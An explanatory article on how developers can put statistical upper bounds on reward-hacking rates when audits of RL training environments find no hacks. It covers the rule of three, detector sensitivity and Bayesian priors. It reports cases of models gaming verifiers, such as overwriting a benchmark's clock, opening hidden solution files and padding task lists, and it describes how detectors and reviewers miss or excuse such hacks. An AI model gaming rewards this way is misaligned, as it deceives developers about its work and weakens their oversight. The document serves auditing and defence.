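# Statistical upper bounds on exploit rates when no reward hacks are observed

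## What a clean audit of training environments is

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use RL to teach language models coding, office work and other skills where software can check the result. These checks are imperfect, and a model sometimes gets a high score without doing the work. Developers therefore search their tasks for such shortcuts before training starts, and sometimes find none. A model could still cheat after such a result, but statistics can put an upper limit on how often, provided that the search met certain conditions.

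A training environment consists of a task, a workspace where the model acts, and a verifier, which is the program or model that checks the result and assigns the reward. In a coding environment, the task might be a bug report, the workspace a copy of the software project, and the verifier the project's test suite. One attempt, from start to reward, is an episode, which many papers call a "rollout" or "trajectory". Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build environments, note that some people use "environment" for a single container with one task and others for a collection with many. An audit needs a definite unit to count, and the simplest choice is to treat each task, with its workspace and verifier, as one environment.

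*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of how it trained the model of that name, describes how rewards change the model's behavior. The model attempts each task 16 times. For coding tasks, each attempt gets a 1 or a 0 from the tests, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward. Attempts above the average become more likely, and attempts below it become less likely. Suppose 15 attempts at a hard task fail honestly and one passes through an undetected trick. The average is 1/16, so the trick scores 15/16 above average and each honest failure scores 1/16 below. Of the 16 attempts, training reinforces only the trick. A rare trick can therefore teach the model a great deal, especially on tasks it cannot yet do.

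### Exploits and hacks

KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors, is a simple example. Its verifier checks that the code gives the right output, then measures its speed with one of Python's standard clock functions, which a program can overwrite. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can replace this function with one that always returns zero, so the verifier reports an infinite speedup for code that may be no faster than before.

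The overwritable clock is an exploit: a way to earn the reward in an environment without doing the intended task. It is a property of the environment, and it has been there since someone wrote the verifier, whether or not any model ever touches it. A reward hack, or hack for short, is an event: an episode in which a model uses an exploit. If a hundred models in a row write honest code for the graphics processor, the number of hacks is zero and the exploit is still there. (Usage varies on this point too. Zhong and colleagues use "exploit" for each single success.)

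The two also have different remedies. Moving the clock into a process that the model cannot modify would close the exploit for every model at once. A stern instruction, or a better-behaved model, only makes hacks less frequent. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted known exploits in text games so that software could register every use of them. Across twelve models facing the same exploits, the average share of runs with a hack went from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate test with five models, an explicit ban on hacking lowered the rates without bringing them to zero. A hack rate therefore always belongs to a pair, a policy and a set of environments. (A policy, in RL, is a model considered as something that chooses actions.)

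Developers want to know about exploits before training because training reinforces whatever earns reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on coding environments with exploits, and its hack rate on a separate set of coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The effects can also extend beyond coding. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a larger model in a similar way. The runs that learned to hack also did worse on tests of wider misconduct, such as framing a colleague for a legal violation, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such change.

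### How an audit proceeds

An audit starts with a sample of the environments that training will use, and the sampling method determines which environments the result applies to. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took the first 50 tasks in the file for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and dropped one that did not run properly. The remaining 49 all came from two of the collection's twelve projects. From a second collection, R2E-Gym, Rajan drew 20 tasks at random across six projects. Only random sampling gives every environment a known chance of inspection, and the usual formulas for an upper bound assume random sampling.

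Next the auditor runs a probing policy in each sampled environment. This policy is a model, with its prompt and tools, whose episodes the audit will search for hacks. Zhong and colleagues told three frontier models to look for shortcuts past the verifier but hid the verifier's code from them. Rajan's attacker was given the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, which it was told not to submit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, audited 712 ordinary benchmark attempts by its own released model, which was not instructed to cheat. Finding no hacks in an audit like *K2-Horizon*'s would mean that the model does not hack unprompted, but finding none from a model that tried hard to hack and could see the tests would be much stronger evidence about the environments.

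Auditors then flag possible hacks, often starting with the episodes that earned reward, since only those can be hacks. The detector, which decides whether an episode was a hack, may be a script, a model, a person or some of these in sequence. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of AI agents, describes several quick checks on the logs. One searches for telltale actions, such as reading the grader's files or fetching code from public hosts. Another looks for a large cluster of episodes with exactly the same score, which usually means that a constant answer earns credit. For the three best episodes in each environment, the auditors also rebuilt the submitted work and looked at what it did. Model judges read more than the log checks do, but they also make more errors. In a test for *BenchShield* (2026), a system for recording how rewards come about, a model that saw only the task,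 the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of the real hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest episodes.

In the last step, someone confirms or dismisses each flag. Zhong and colleagues had a model judge review 4,848 episodes that had passed a verifier, and it labelled three quarters of them hacks. The team checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false alarms. Rajan instead ran the code and counted a passing patch as a cheat only if it behaved differently from the correct fix on at least one test input. This cleared three of 14 suspect tasks, where the supposed cheat was the correct fix itself.

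The rule for dismissing suspected hacks needs as much care as the search, because a clean audit is one in which no hack was *confirmed*. An auditor with a lenient rule can reach zero by dismissing every suspected hack. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, is open about how it decides what to count. Model reviewers read every attempt, people check each finding that counts toward the total, and the released data list eleven borderline cases left out of it, including a brief edit to a local build script. The total also includes attempts to cheat that the environment blocked. Under the definitions above, a blocked attempt is not a hack because it did not earn the reward, but it does show that the model was looking for one. A developer who saw five blocked attempts and no hacks should report both numbers.

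Clean audits do occur, but rarely in public collections. In tests for *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), a team of three frontier models hacked 409 of 1,860 command-line tasks. Xiaomi's engineers ran a dedicated hack agent on their environments, fixed the weaknesses it found and ran it again. Each new round exposed more weaknesses, until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment. Xiaomi had repaired the environments against this particular agent, however, and a different one might still have found exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* also warns that the policy may discover new shortcuts as it changes, so Xiaomi kept auditing throughout training, where the logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2%.

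*Avalon-M1* reports that its developers audited their environments before launch but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these fixes repaired broken tasks rather than exploits, but 60 environments had been leaking some form of the reference answer to the model, often through something as simple as an error message.

### Two hundred environments, ten episodes each

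Suppose a developer draws 200 environments at random from a pool of many thousand and runs a probing policy ten times in each, starting fresh every time, for a total of 2,000 episodes. The detector flags some episodes, and reviewers investigate every flag and confirm no hacks. This example is invented, but its scale is ordinary. Zhong and colleagues probed 1,968 tasks, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 episodes.

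The developer can make claims about two quantities in this pool. The hack rate per episode is the probability that this policy hacks in a randomly chosen episode. The hackable share is the fraction of environments in which a stated attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts, here ten. The data do not show that either is zero, but they do rule out high values. This is naturally reported as an upper bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, by convention 95%. For n independent trials without an event, the 95% bound is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends this shortcut, known as the rule of three, to laboratories whose safety tests find no failures.

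A claim about the coming training run needs more evidence, partly because training involves so many episodes. Suppose the policy hacks once in 2,000 episodes. The chance of seeing no hacks in 2,000 independent episodes is then 0.9995 to the power 2,000, or about 37%, so a clean audit would be unsurprising. Xiaomi trained on batches of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, roughly 25,000 episodes. At the same rate, a single batch would contain about a dozen hacks. The audit also measured a fixed policy, which training will change. If the detector missed the hacks in that batch, each would earn reward, and the rate in later batches would probably be higher.

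Between the count of zero and either claim stand five assumptions:

- The detector recognises hacks when they occur, or misses a share of them that the auditor knows, because a kind of hack that it cannot see will count as zero however common it is.
- The unit of the count fits the claim: the example has 2,000 episodes with which to estimate how often the policy hacks, but only 200 environments with which to estimate how many of them a policy can hack.
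- The episodes are independent, which repeated attempts at the same task may well not be; all four confirmed hacks in the *Occamy-1.0* audit came from repeated runs of one task.
- The probing policy searches as well as the trained model will at any point in the run, a demanding condition given that Rajan's hackable share went from 22.4% to 57.8% when a stronger model took over the attack.
- The sample represents the environments that training will use, in the same versions and proportions, although in a run like that of *Avalon-M1* new environments arrive midway and the mix shifts towards whatever the model is currently learning from.

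## Computing the upper bound when no hack was seen

If p is the hack rate per episode and episodes are independent, the probability that n episodes contain no hack is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, ten episodes would contain no hack about 90% of the time, but 2,000 episodes would contain none in only about two of every billion audits. A developer who has seen 2,000 episodes without a hack can therefore rule out a rate of 1%, but not a rate of one in a million, at which almost every audit of this size would contain no hack.

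The upper bound lies between these two rates, at the point where a clean audit would have been a surprise. At 95% confidence, a surprise means a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and solving for p gives the exact bound:

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2,000, the upper bound is 0.1497%, or about one hack in 670 episodes. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than 5% of audits of this size would find no hacks.

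Logarithms lead to a simpler formula. The natural logarithm of the first equation is n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 2.996. Rounding up gives the rule of three:

p ≈ 3/n

The approximation and the rounding both make the bound slightly too high, so the rule is conservative. At n = 30 it gives 10%, compared with an exact value of 9.5%, and at n = 2,000 both come to 0.15%. Only very small samples need the exact formula. After three clean episodes, the rule gives a useless bound of 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

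The rule comes from medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, for doctors who had treated a number of patients without a mishap. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths for the new keyhole operations. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. No series reported a patient who had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest. The bound was higher for the small series because those surgeons had less evidence that they were safe. As Eypasch and colleagues point out, it does not mean that they were more dangerous.

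### Other confidence levels and the two-sided interval

A different confidence level changes only the constant in the numerator, which is 2.3 for 90% confidence, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many clean episodes for the same bound, while a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many at the same confidence level.

Statistical software often prints 3.7/n where the rule gives 3/n. It usually computes a Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any number of events and has both a lower and an upper limit. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so with zero events the upper limit is the rate at which a clean audit has a 2.5% chance. Bland, in *Detecting a single event*, tabulates these limits as 12% for 30 cases and 0.18% for 2,000. The lower limit is zero, and no rate can lie below it, so the printed "95%" interval has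 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad explains in *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero*. GraphPad advises users who want the 95% bound to ask the program for a 90% interval. According to Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is the only popular non-Bayesian method that leads to 3/n. Two developers who each found no hacks in 2,000 cases could report 0.15% and 0.18%, both labelled 95%, so developers should state whether their bound is one-sided.

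### What the 95% refers to

When an audit finds no hacks, the observed rate is 0/n, which is zero whether the audit covered ten episodes or ten million. The textbook margin of error depends on the observed rate multiplied by one minus that rate, so it is also zero. This wrongly implies that the audit leaves no uncertainty about the true rate. Bland therefore works from the exact probabilities.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many audits, including those that find hacks. Scholz (2007), who derives one-sided bounds of this kind, calls them exact because their lowest probability of covering the true rate equals the stated confidence. Suppose a hundred developers each run 2,000 episodes on a different pool of environments, and the true rate is 0.2% in every pool. About 98 of them will see at least one hack and report an upper bound of at least 0.24%, which is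 above the true rate. The other two will see no hacks and report 0.15%, which is below it. The method is then correct in about 98 of 100 audits, which satisfies the 95% confidence level, but the bound is wrong in every audit that found no hacks.

A developer with a clean audit therefore cannot say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.15%. That probability also depends on how common bad pools were to begin with, which the developer would have to assume in the prior of a Bayesian calculation.

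The three in 3/n is an upper bound on the *average* number of hacks in n episodes. Reading it as a limit on the number of hacks in a future sample is another mistake, which Tuyl and colleagues list among the incorrect extensions of the rule. The actual number varies around the average, so if the true rate were exactly 0.15%, the next 2,000 episodes would contain more than three hacks about 35% of the time.

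### How often a bad rate gives a clean result

Before the audit, a developer can also use (1 − p)^n to find how often an audit of a given size would show no hacks even though the true rate p is high enough to matter. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calls this the false-certification probability and calculates it for tests that try to elicit harmful answers from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to hacks.

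| True rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

*Chance that a test finds nothing, from What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove.*

The first column uses the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts. If a model's true exploit rate is one in a thousand, a test of that size has a 59% chance of showing no exploits. Getting that chance below 5% takes 2,995 trials, and getting it below 1% takes 4,603. If the true rate is one in ten thousand, getting the chance below 5% takes about 30,000 trials.

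The developer with 2,000 episodes would have seen no hacks about one time in seven if the true rate were 0.1%. If 0.1% was the rate that mattered, the audit should have had 3,000 episodes, which the developer could have calculated before running it.

The same paper points out that an evaluator can change the scoring rule as well as the number of trials. The rate in these calculations is the rate at which the scoring rule *records* an event. A stricter judge that also flags borderline cases records more events, so it is less likely to record none by chance. A laxer judge is more likely to record none, and a developer who ignores this will report a bound that is too low.

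### Correcting for missed hacks

So far the calculation has assumed that the detector catches every hack. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of real hacks that it flags. An episode now adds to the count only if the policy hacks *and* the detector notices, which happens with probability p × s. The chance of a count of zero becomes (1 − ps)^n, and the steps above lead to ps ≈ 3/n, or:

p ≈ 3/(ns)

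With a sensitivity of 0.8, the bound for 2,000 episodes rises from 0.15% to 0.19%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it doubles to 0.30%. A developer who knows the sensitivity can make up for a mediocre detector with more data, since 2,500 episodes at a sensitivity of 0.8 give the same bound as 2,000 at a sensitivity of 1. If the sensitivity is zero, however, no number of episodes gives any bound.

In the formula, s is the sensitivity of the whole detection process, from episode to final count. If a model judge flags 80% of hacks and human reviewers confirm 90% of the real hacks among those flags, the overall sensitivity is 0.72 and the bound is 0.21%. False alarms do not appear in the formula, as long as reviewers clear them correctly.

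Developers have to measure sensitivity, usually by running the detector on known hacks, and the result is uncertain. Suppose a detector catches 20 known hacks out of 20. The rule of three applies here too, with missed hacks as the unobserved event. A detector with a true sensitivity of 86% would catch all 20 about 5% of the time, so developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the sensitivity exceeds 86%. To show that it exceeds 95%, the detector would have to catch 59 out of 59.

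A careful developer might put the 86% into the formula, which gives a bound of 0.17%. This combines two worst-case figures, each with a 5% risk of error, so the developer can guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. Using 97.5% confidence for each figure restores the overall 95% and raises the bound to 0.22%. This bound is probably too cautious, because the two estimates would seldom both err badly in the same direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes a related objection to the rule of three, which is that the pessimism compounds beyond the stated 5% when decision makers combine several figures from the rule. For a single audit with a well-tested detector, the difference between 0.17% and 0.22% hardly matters. A much larger error arises when the known hacks in the test differ from the hacks the policy would commit.

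### How often detectors miss hacks

Software can catch nearly every use of an exploit that the auditor has planted. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, copied the reference solution and the tests of 89 command-line tasks into a folder inside the model's workspace, and set up file watchers that logged every access. GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 30 of 87 runs when the prompt did not mention them, and in none of 89 runs when the prompt prohibited accessing files with solutions or tests. As a rough guide, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 3.3% for zero in 89 runs.

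The 3.3% covers only the two planted hacks, under that one instruction. The log would not have shown a model reaching the reward by another route, so the paper describes all its rates as lower bounds on true hacking. In the earlier text-game study by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini never opened a hidden solution file and never read or edited its opponent's prompt, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 40% of runs. An auditor who watched only for the first three hacks would have missed this and recorded no hacking.

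Real audits rely heavily on model judges because nobody knows in advance which exploits the environments contain. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested judges on a bookkeeping task in which an agent had to reconcile a list of orders. The agent's score was the fraction of listed orders marked complete, so it could cheat by deleting unfinished orders or marking them complete without doing the work. Software replayed each episode to establish what had happened. In 60 episodes, the agent tried one of these tricks 14 times and failed honestly 35 times.

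In the main test, which Kezendirane had specified in advance, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 hacks and wrongly flagged one honest failure. A sensitivity of 9/14 would raise the developer's bound from 0.15% to 0.23%. But with only 14 cases, the 95% interval for the sensitivity is 39% to 84%, which corresponds to bounds from 0.38% down to 0.18%. A much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 with one prompt and 13 with another, but with the second prompt it also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. A simple program that checked for the two known tricks caught all 14.

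Kezendirane then scripted episodes with a trick that neither the program nor any prompt mentioned. The agent added orders nobody had requested and completed them, which raised the fraction marked complete. The program and Gemini both missed all 25 episodes in the main test of this trick. By the exact formula, 25 misses out of 25 give an upper bound of 11% on Gemini's sensitivity to this trick. Even at 11%, the developer's bound would be about 1.3%, nine times the uncorrected figure. The small Llama judge flagged all 25 when it saw the full log, but each of its explanations described a deletion that never happened. The experiment used one artificial task and small agents, so the percentages will not apply to other audits, but it shows that a detector's success on known exploits can be almost useless for predicting its success on a new one.

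*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes a larger test that covers more kinds of hack. It uses 517 coding transcripts, written by a model and checked by software engineers. Of these, 249 were honest and the rest contained hacks of 54 kinds. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "Detection Rate" of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several side by side. A developer cannot use this rate as s, because it is an average of F1 scores, which reflect false alarms as well as missed hacks.

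In the one-at-a-time test, Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript, but it missed a large share of the hacks. A developer who chose a judge for its lack of false alarms would pick this one, and could then get clean audits from environments with many exploits. Judges that noticed a hack could usually name its type when it involved tampering with tests, but did much worse with leaked information or misused tools, where they had to understand what the user wanted.

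Tests that the model cannot see detect hacks with less effort. A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones was probably fitted to the visible tests, although it may also be an honest attempt with a bug. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built on programming problems, found that no outright hack passed all the hidden tests on clearly worded problems. It recommends hidden tests as a first filter but warns that they are "not foolproof". They work less well against hacks that do not depend on the tests, such as KernelBench's overwritten clock.

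Sensitivity also depends on transcript length. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger (2026) in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. A sensitivity measured on short transcripts will therefore be too high for an audit of day-long tasks.

Because sensitivity varies so much between kinds of hack, a single value of s is an average over whatever mixture the policy would produce. If half of all hacks were of a kind the detector never sees, a sensitivity measured as 0.8 on the other kinds would be 0.4 overall, and the bound for 2,000 episodes would be 0.37%. The auditor can't estimate the share of undetectable hacks from the audit's own data. It is safer to limit the claim to the kinds of hack on which the auditor has tested the detector, and to say that the audit gives no bound for the others.

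### When reviewers dismiss every flag

A detector can also notice a hack and excuse it. In the test of the unfamiliar trick, Gemini's explanations usually mentioned the extra orders (in all 25 episodes with one prompt) but never called them manipulation, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The judges that Deshpande and colleagues studied also excused hacks, because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, the agent had been open about its shortcut, or the shortcut looked like ordinary poor engineering.

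Human reviewers can make the same excuses, and the bound then depends on whether they are right. Suppose the detector flags five of the 2,000 episodes and the reviewers dismiss all five. If they are right, the Clopper-Pearson bound is 0.15%. If one of the five was a real hack, the bound is 0.24%, and if all five were real, it is 0.53%. Reporting the bound both with and without the dismissed flags shows readers how much it depends on the reviewers' judgment.

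The developer can also test the reviewers' judgment by mixing known hacks into the flagged episodes without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers dismiss three of ten such hacks, the best estimate of s falls by 30%, regardless of how well the detector performs.

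## Bayesian bounds and what the prior adds

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the hack rate in a particular pool is low, which a confidence bound does not. The developer must first state how probable each possible rate seemed before the audit, and these probabilities are called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the chance of getting the audit's result at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior, and the Bayesian 95% bound is the rate with 95% of the posterior probability below it.

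For a clean audit of n independent episodes, the multiplier is (1 − p)^n, the same expression as in the exact bound. The algebra is easiest if the prior is a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the rates from 0 to 1, with two parameters, a and b, and a height at p proportional to:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

Multiplying this by (1 − p)^n adds n to the second exponent and leaves the first unchanged, so the posterior after n clean episodes is Beta(a, b + n). A hack would have added one to a instead. The parameters a and b act like counts of earlier hacks and clean episodes, although neither has to be a whole number. The posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), which is also the probability that the next episode will be a hack.

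The bound depends heavily on *a*, which the developer chooses before the audit. A clean audit leaves *a* unchanged, however many episodes the developer runs.

### Priors meant to be neutral

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate from 0 to 100% equally probable. The posterior is then Beta(1, n + 1), and *The Bayesian Way* (2025) derives the bound from it in a few lines:

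p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1))

With a uniform prior, the Bayesian bound equals the exact bound from the previous section with one extra clean episode. For n = 2,000, it is 0.1496% instead of 0.1497%. A developer who accepts this prior can therefore say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.15%.

The two-sided version of this interval runs from 0.0013% to 0.18%, so it excludes a rate of zero. That exclusion is absurd when the audit found no hacks, and the one-sided bound avoids it.

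Other priors could also be called neutral. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), comes from a rule designed to give equivalent answers whether the statistician works with rates, odds or some other scale. It is U-shaped, with more probability near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposed Beta(1/3, 1/3), which puts even more probability near 0 and 1. The table compares these priors after 2,000 clean episodes.

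| Prior | 95% bound | Chance that the next episode is a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.150% | 1 in 2,002 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.096% | 1 in 4,002 |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.074% | 1 in 6,002 |

The ratios between the bounds are nearly the same after two million episodes as after two thousand, because each bound is a constant (3.0, 1.9 and 1.5 respectively) divided by roughly n. The bound approaches zero as a does. With a Beta(0, 0) prior, which some statisticians regard as the purest expression of ignorance, the posterior is not a valid probability distribution when an audit finds no hacks.

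Kerman's argument for 1/3 applies to audits that find at least one exploit. With one event in 40 trials, the observed rate is 2.5%, and the uniform prior gives a 73% probability that the true rate is higher. The Jeffreys prior gives 57% and Kerman's gives 51%, close to an even split. Kerman attributes the uniform prior's high figure to its mean of 50%, which pulls every estimate upward. Defining neutrality as an even split fails at zero events, because no rate lies below zero. Kerman concedes that the prior then has to supply all the evidence that the rate is above zero.

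Tuyl and colleagues defend the uniform prior, partly because it is one of only two common priors that reproduce the rule of three. This is useful in audits. If the true rate were 0.1%, an audit of 2,000 episodes would find no hacks 13.5% of the time, and a developer using the Jeffreys prior would then report a bound of 0.096%, which is too low. The uniform prior's bound of 0.15% would still be correct. Kerman replies that the average matters more than the worst case, and that any prior gives correct 95% bounds on average if true rates follow it. But no developer knows that hack rates follow the Jeffreys prior's Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, so the uniform prior is the safer default. The choice changes the bound by at most a factor of two, much less than the ninefold error from a detector that misses a new kind of hack.

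### Using what the developer already knows

All three priors poorly describe what anyone believes about reward hacking, because each is symmetric and so gives a 50% chance that the policy hacks in more than half of all episodes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that statisticians should instead use priors that incorporate existing knowledge, above all when the data contain no events.

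Winkler and colleagues' first example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both beliefs, and after 167 patients without a reaction the bound is 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues also varied the strength of this prior from the equivalent of 1 earlier patient to 5,000 earlier patients, and the bound never exceeded 0.4%.

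In the same paper, Winkler and colleagues object to using an upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the false-positive rate. With that figure, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, the probability that she was ill was 1.8%. The probability rose to 5.3% with the average of a posterior that also included expert opinion about the test. The upper bound was supposed to be conservative, but it made the illness look less likely. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid about the whole posterior instead of picking one conservative number.

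An auditor can make the same mistake with a detector. Suppose the detector raised no false alarms in 3,000 honest episodes, and in training it flags an episode from a policy thought to hack in 1 of every 2,000 episodes. If the auditor uses the upper bound of 0.1% as the false-alarm rate, and the detector catches nearly all hacks, the flagged episode has a 33% chance of being a real hack. If the auditor instead uses the posterior mean under a uniform prior, 1 in 3,002, the chance is 60%. The upper bound is meant to be cautious, but using it here could lead reviewers to dismiss a real hack. For a single best estimate of a rate without any prior, *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* recommends 2/(5n), or 1 in 5,000 after 2,000 clean episodes.

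An informative prior is only as reliable as the beliefs behind it, and a developer who wants to start training has a motive to choose one that gives a low bound. A developer might, for example, defend a Beta(1, 28,000) prior by pointing to careful engineering. After 2,000 clean episodes the bound is 3/30,000, or 0.01%, fifteen times lower than the rule of three gives. But the prior alone, which is equivalent to assuming 28,000 clean episodes, already gave a bound of 0.0107% before the audit began.

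Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found the same problem in safety-critical software. They considered a program that was required to have a median time to failure of a million hours and had run for 1,000 hours in testing without failing. An observer could conclude that it met the requirement only if their prior already gave it close to an even chance of surviving a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such priors were usually justified, because software engineers had historically made many strong claims for particular methods with little evidence.

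Even an honest developer may find it hard to express beliefs as a prior distribution. Winkler and colleagues did this by fitting a Beta distribution to a mean and a 95% limit. Kerman applied their method to a trial with two adverse events among 1,400 patients, where two different distributions met both conditions, Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). After 2,000 episodes with no observed exploits, a developer who had specified only the mean and the limit could report a bound of 0.010% using the first distribution or 0.052% using the second.

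A prior from earlier audits is easier to check. Suppose the same probing policy hacked twice in 4,000 episodes on a previous pool built in the same way. Adding those counts to a uniform prior gives Beta(3, 3,999), and 2,000 clean episodes on the new pool bring the bound to 0.10%. Kerman advises against taking earlier data at face value, because one trial differs from the next. If the developer counts the old audit at a tenth of its size, the bound is 0.14%. Both bounds are lower than the uniform prior's 0.15%, but by far less than the bound based on 28,000 imaginary episodes was. An informative prior is easiest to judge if the developer fixes it before the audit and also reports the uniform-prior bound.

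### Allowing for no exploit at all

Every Beta prior in the table assigns zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, so no number of clean episodes can establish that a pool has no exploits. Some developers will find this unreasonable, because software is sometimes correct and a simple verifier may have no exploit. A developer can instead put some of the prior probability on exactly zero and spread the rest over positive rates. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) develop this kind of prior for safety-critical programs in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*.

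Suppose the developer gives even odds to "no exploit at all" and to some positive hack rate. If there is no exploit, a clean audit is certain. If there is one, the chance of a clean audit depends on what the developer assumes about the rate. With a uniform distribution over rates, the chance that n episodes are all clean is 1/(n + 1), here 1 in 2,001. The probability of no exploit after the audit is then:

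1 / (1 + 1/2,001) = 99.95%

Now suppose instead that an exploit, if present, would lead to a hack once in 10,000 episodes. An audit of 2,000 episodes would miss it 82% of the time, and the result is:

1 / (1 + 0.82) = 55%

Both calculations use the same data and prior odds. At an assumed rate of one in 1,000, the answer would be 88%.

The difference arises because a clean audit supports "no exploit" only by providing evidence against the alternative. The uniform distribution puts 99% of the alternative's probability on hack rates above 1%, which 2,000 clean episodes rule out almost completely. The developer has therefore compared "no exploit" with an alternative that hardly anyone would propose for a tested environment. A hack rate of one in 10,000 makes a clean audit nearly as likely as no exploit does, so a clean audit provides little evidence for one over the other.

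Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform alternative's apparent caution deceptive. It assumes that faulty software fails half the time on average, which looks pessimistic but leads to optimistic conclusions. A developer can avoid this by choosing the alternative least favourable to the desired conclusion. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) has assessors assign probabilities to a few ranges of failure rates, then places each probability at the lower end of its range to find the most pessimistic answer about fault-freeness. In the example, a developer who is sure only that any exploit would produce hacks at a rate of *at least* one in 10,000 can report 55% as a minimum. If the developer cannot rule out lower rates, the minimum is closer to the initial 50%.

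The even odds also need to be justified. To estimate the chance of success from a past record, Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that also follows from a uniform prior. After n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team whose last five pools had no exploits could claim 6/7, or 86%, for the sixth if the new pool resembled the old ones and the team knew that the old ones had no exploits. It would rarely know this, because its evidence would be other clean audits. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest moving the lump of prior probability from zero to a rate too low to matter in use, since long experience can support a claim that the rate is that low.

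One confirmed hack reduces the probability of "no exploit" to zero, however large it was before. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product after its first failure. The repaired product counts as new and needs a new prior. An environment also needs a new prior after the developer patches its verifier.

### A single environment

For a pool of thousands of environments, a 50% prior probability of no exploits at all is far too high. Three frontier models hacked 22% of the command-line tasks in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. If each environment independently had a 22% chance of being hackable, a pool of just 200 would have less than a one in a billion billion chance of containing no hackable environments. A single environment, however, has a good chance of being free of exploits.

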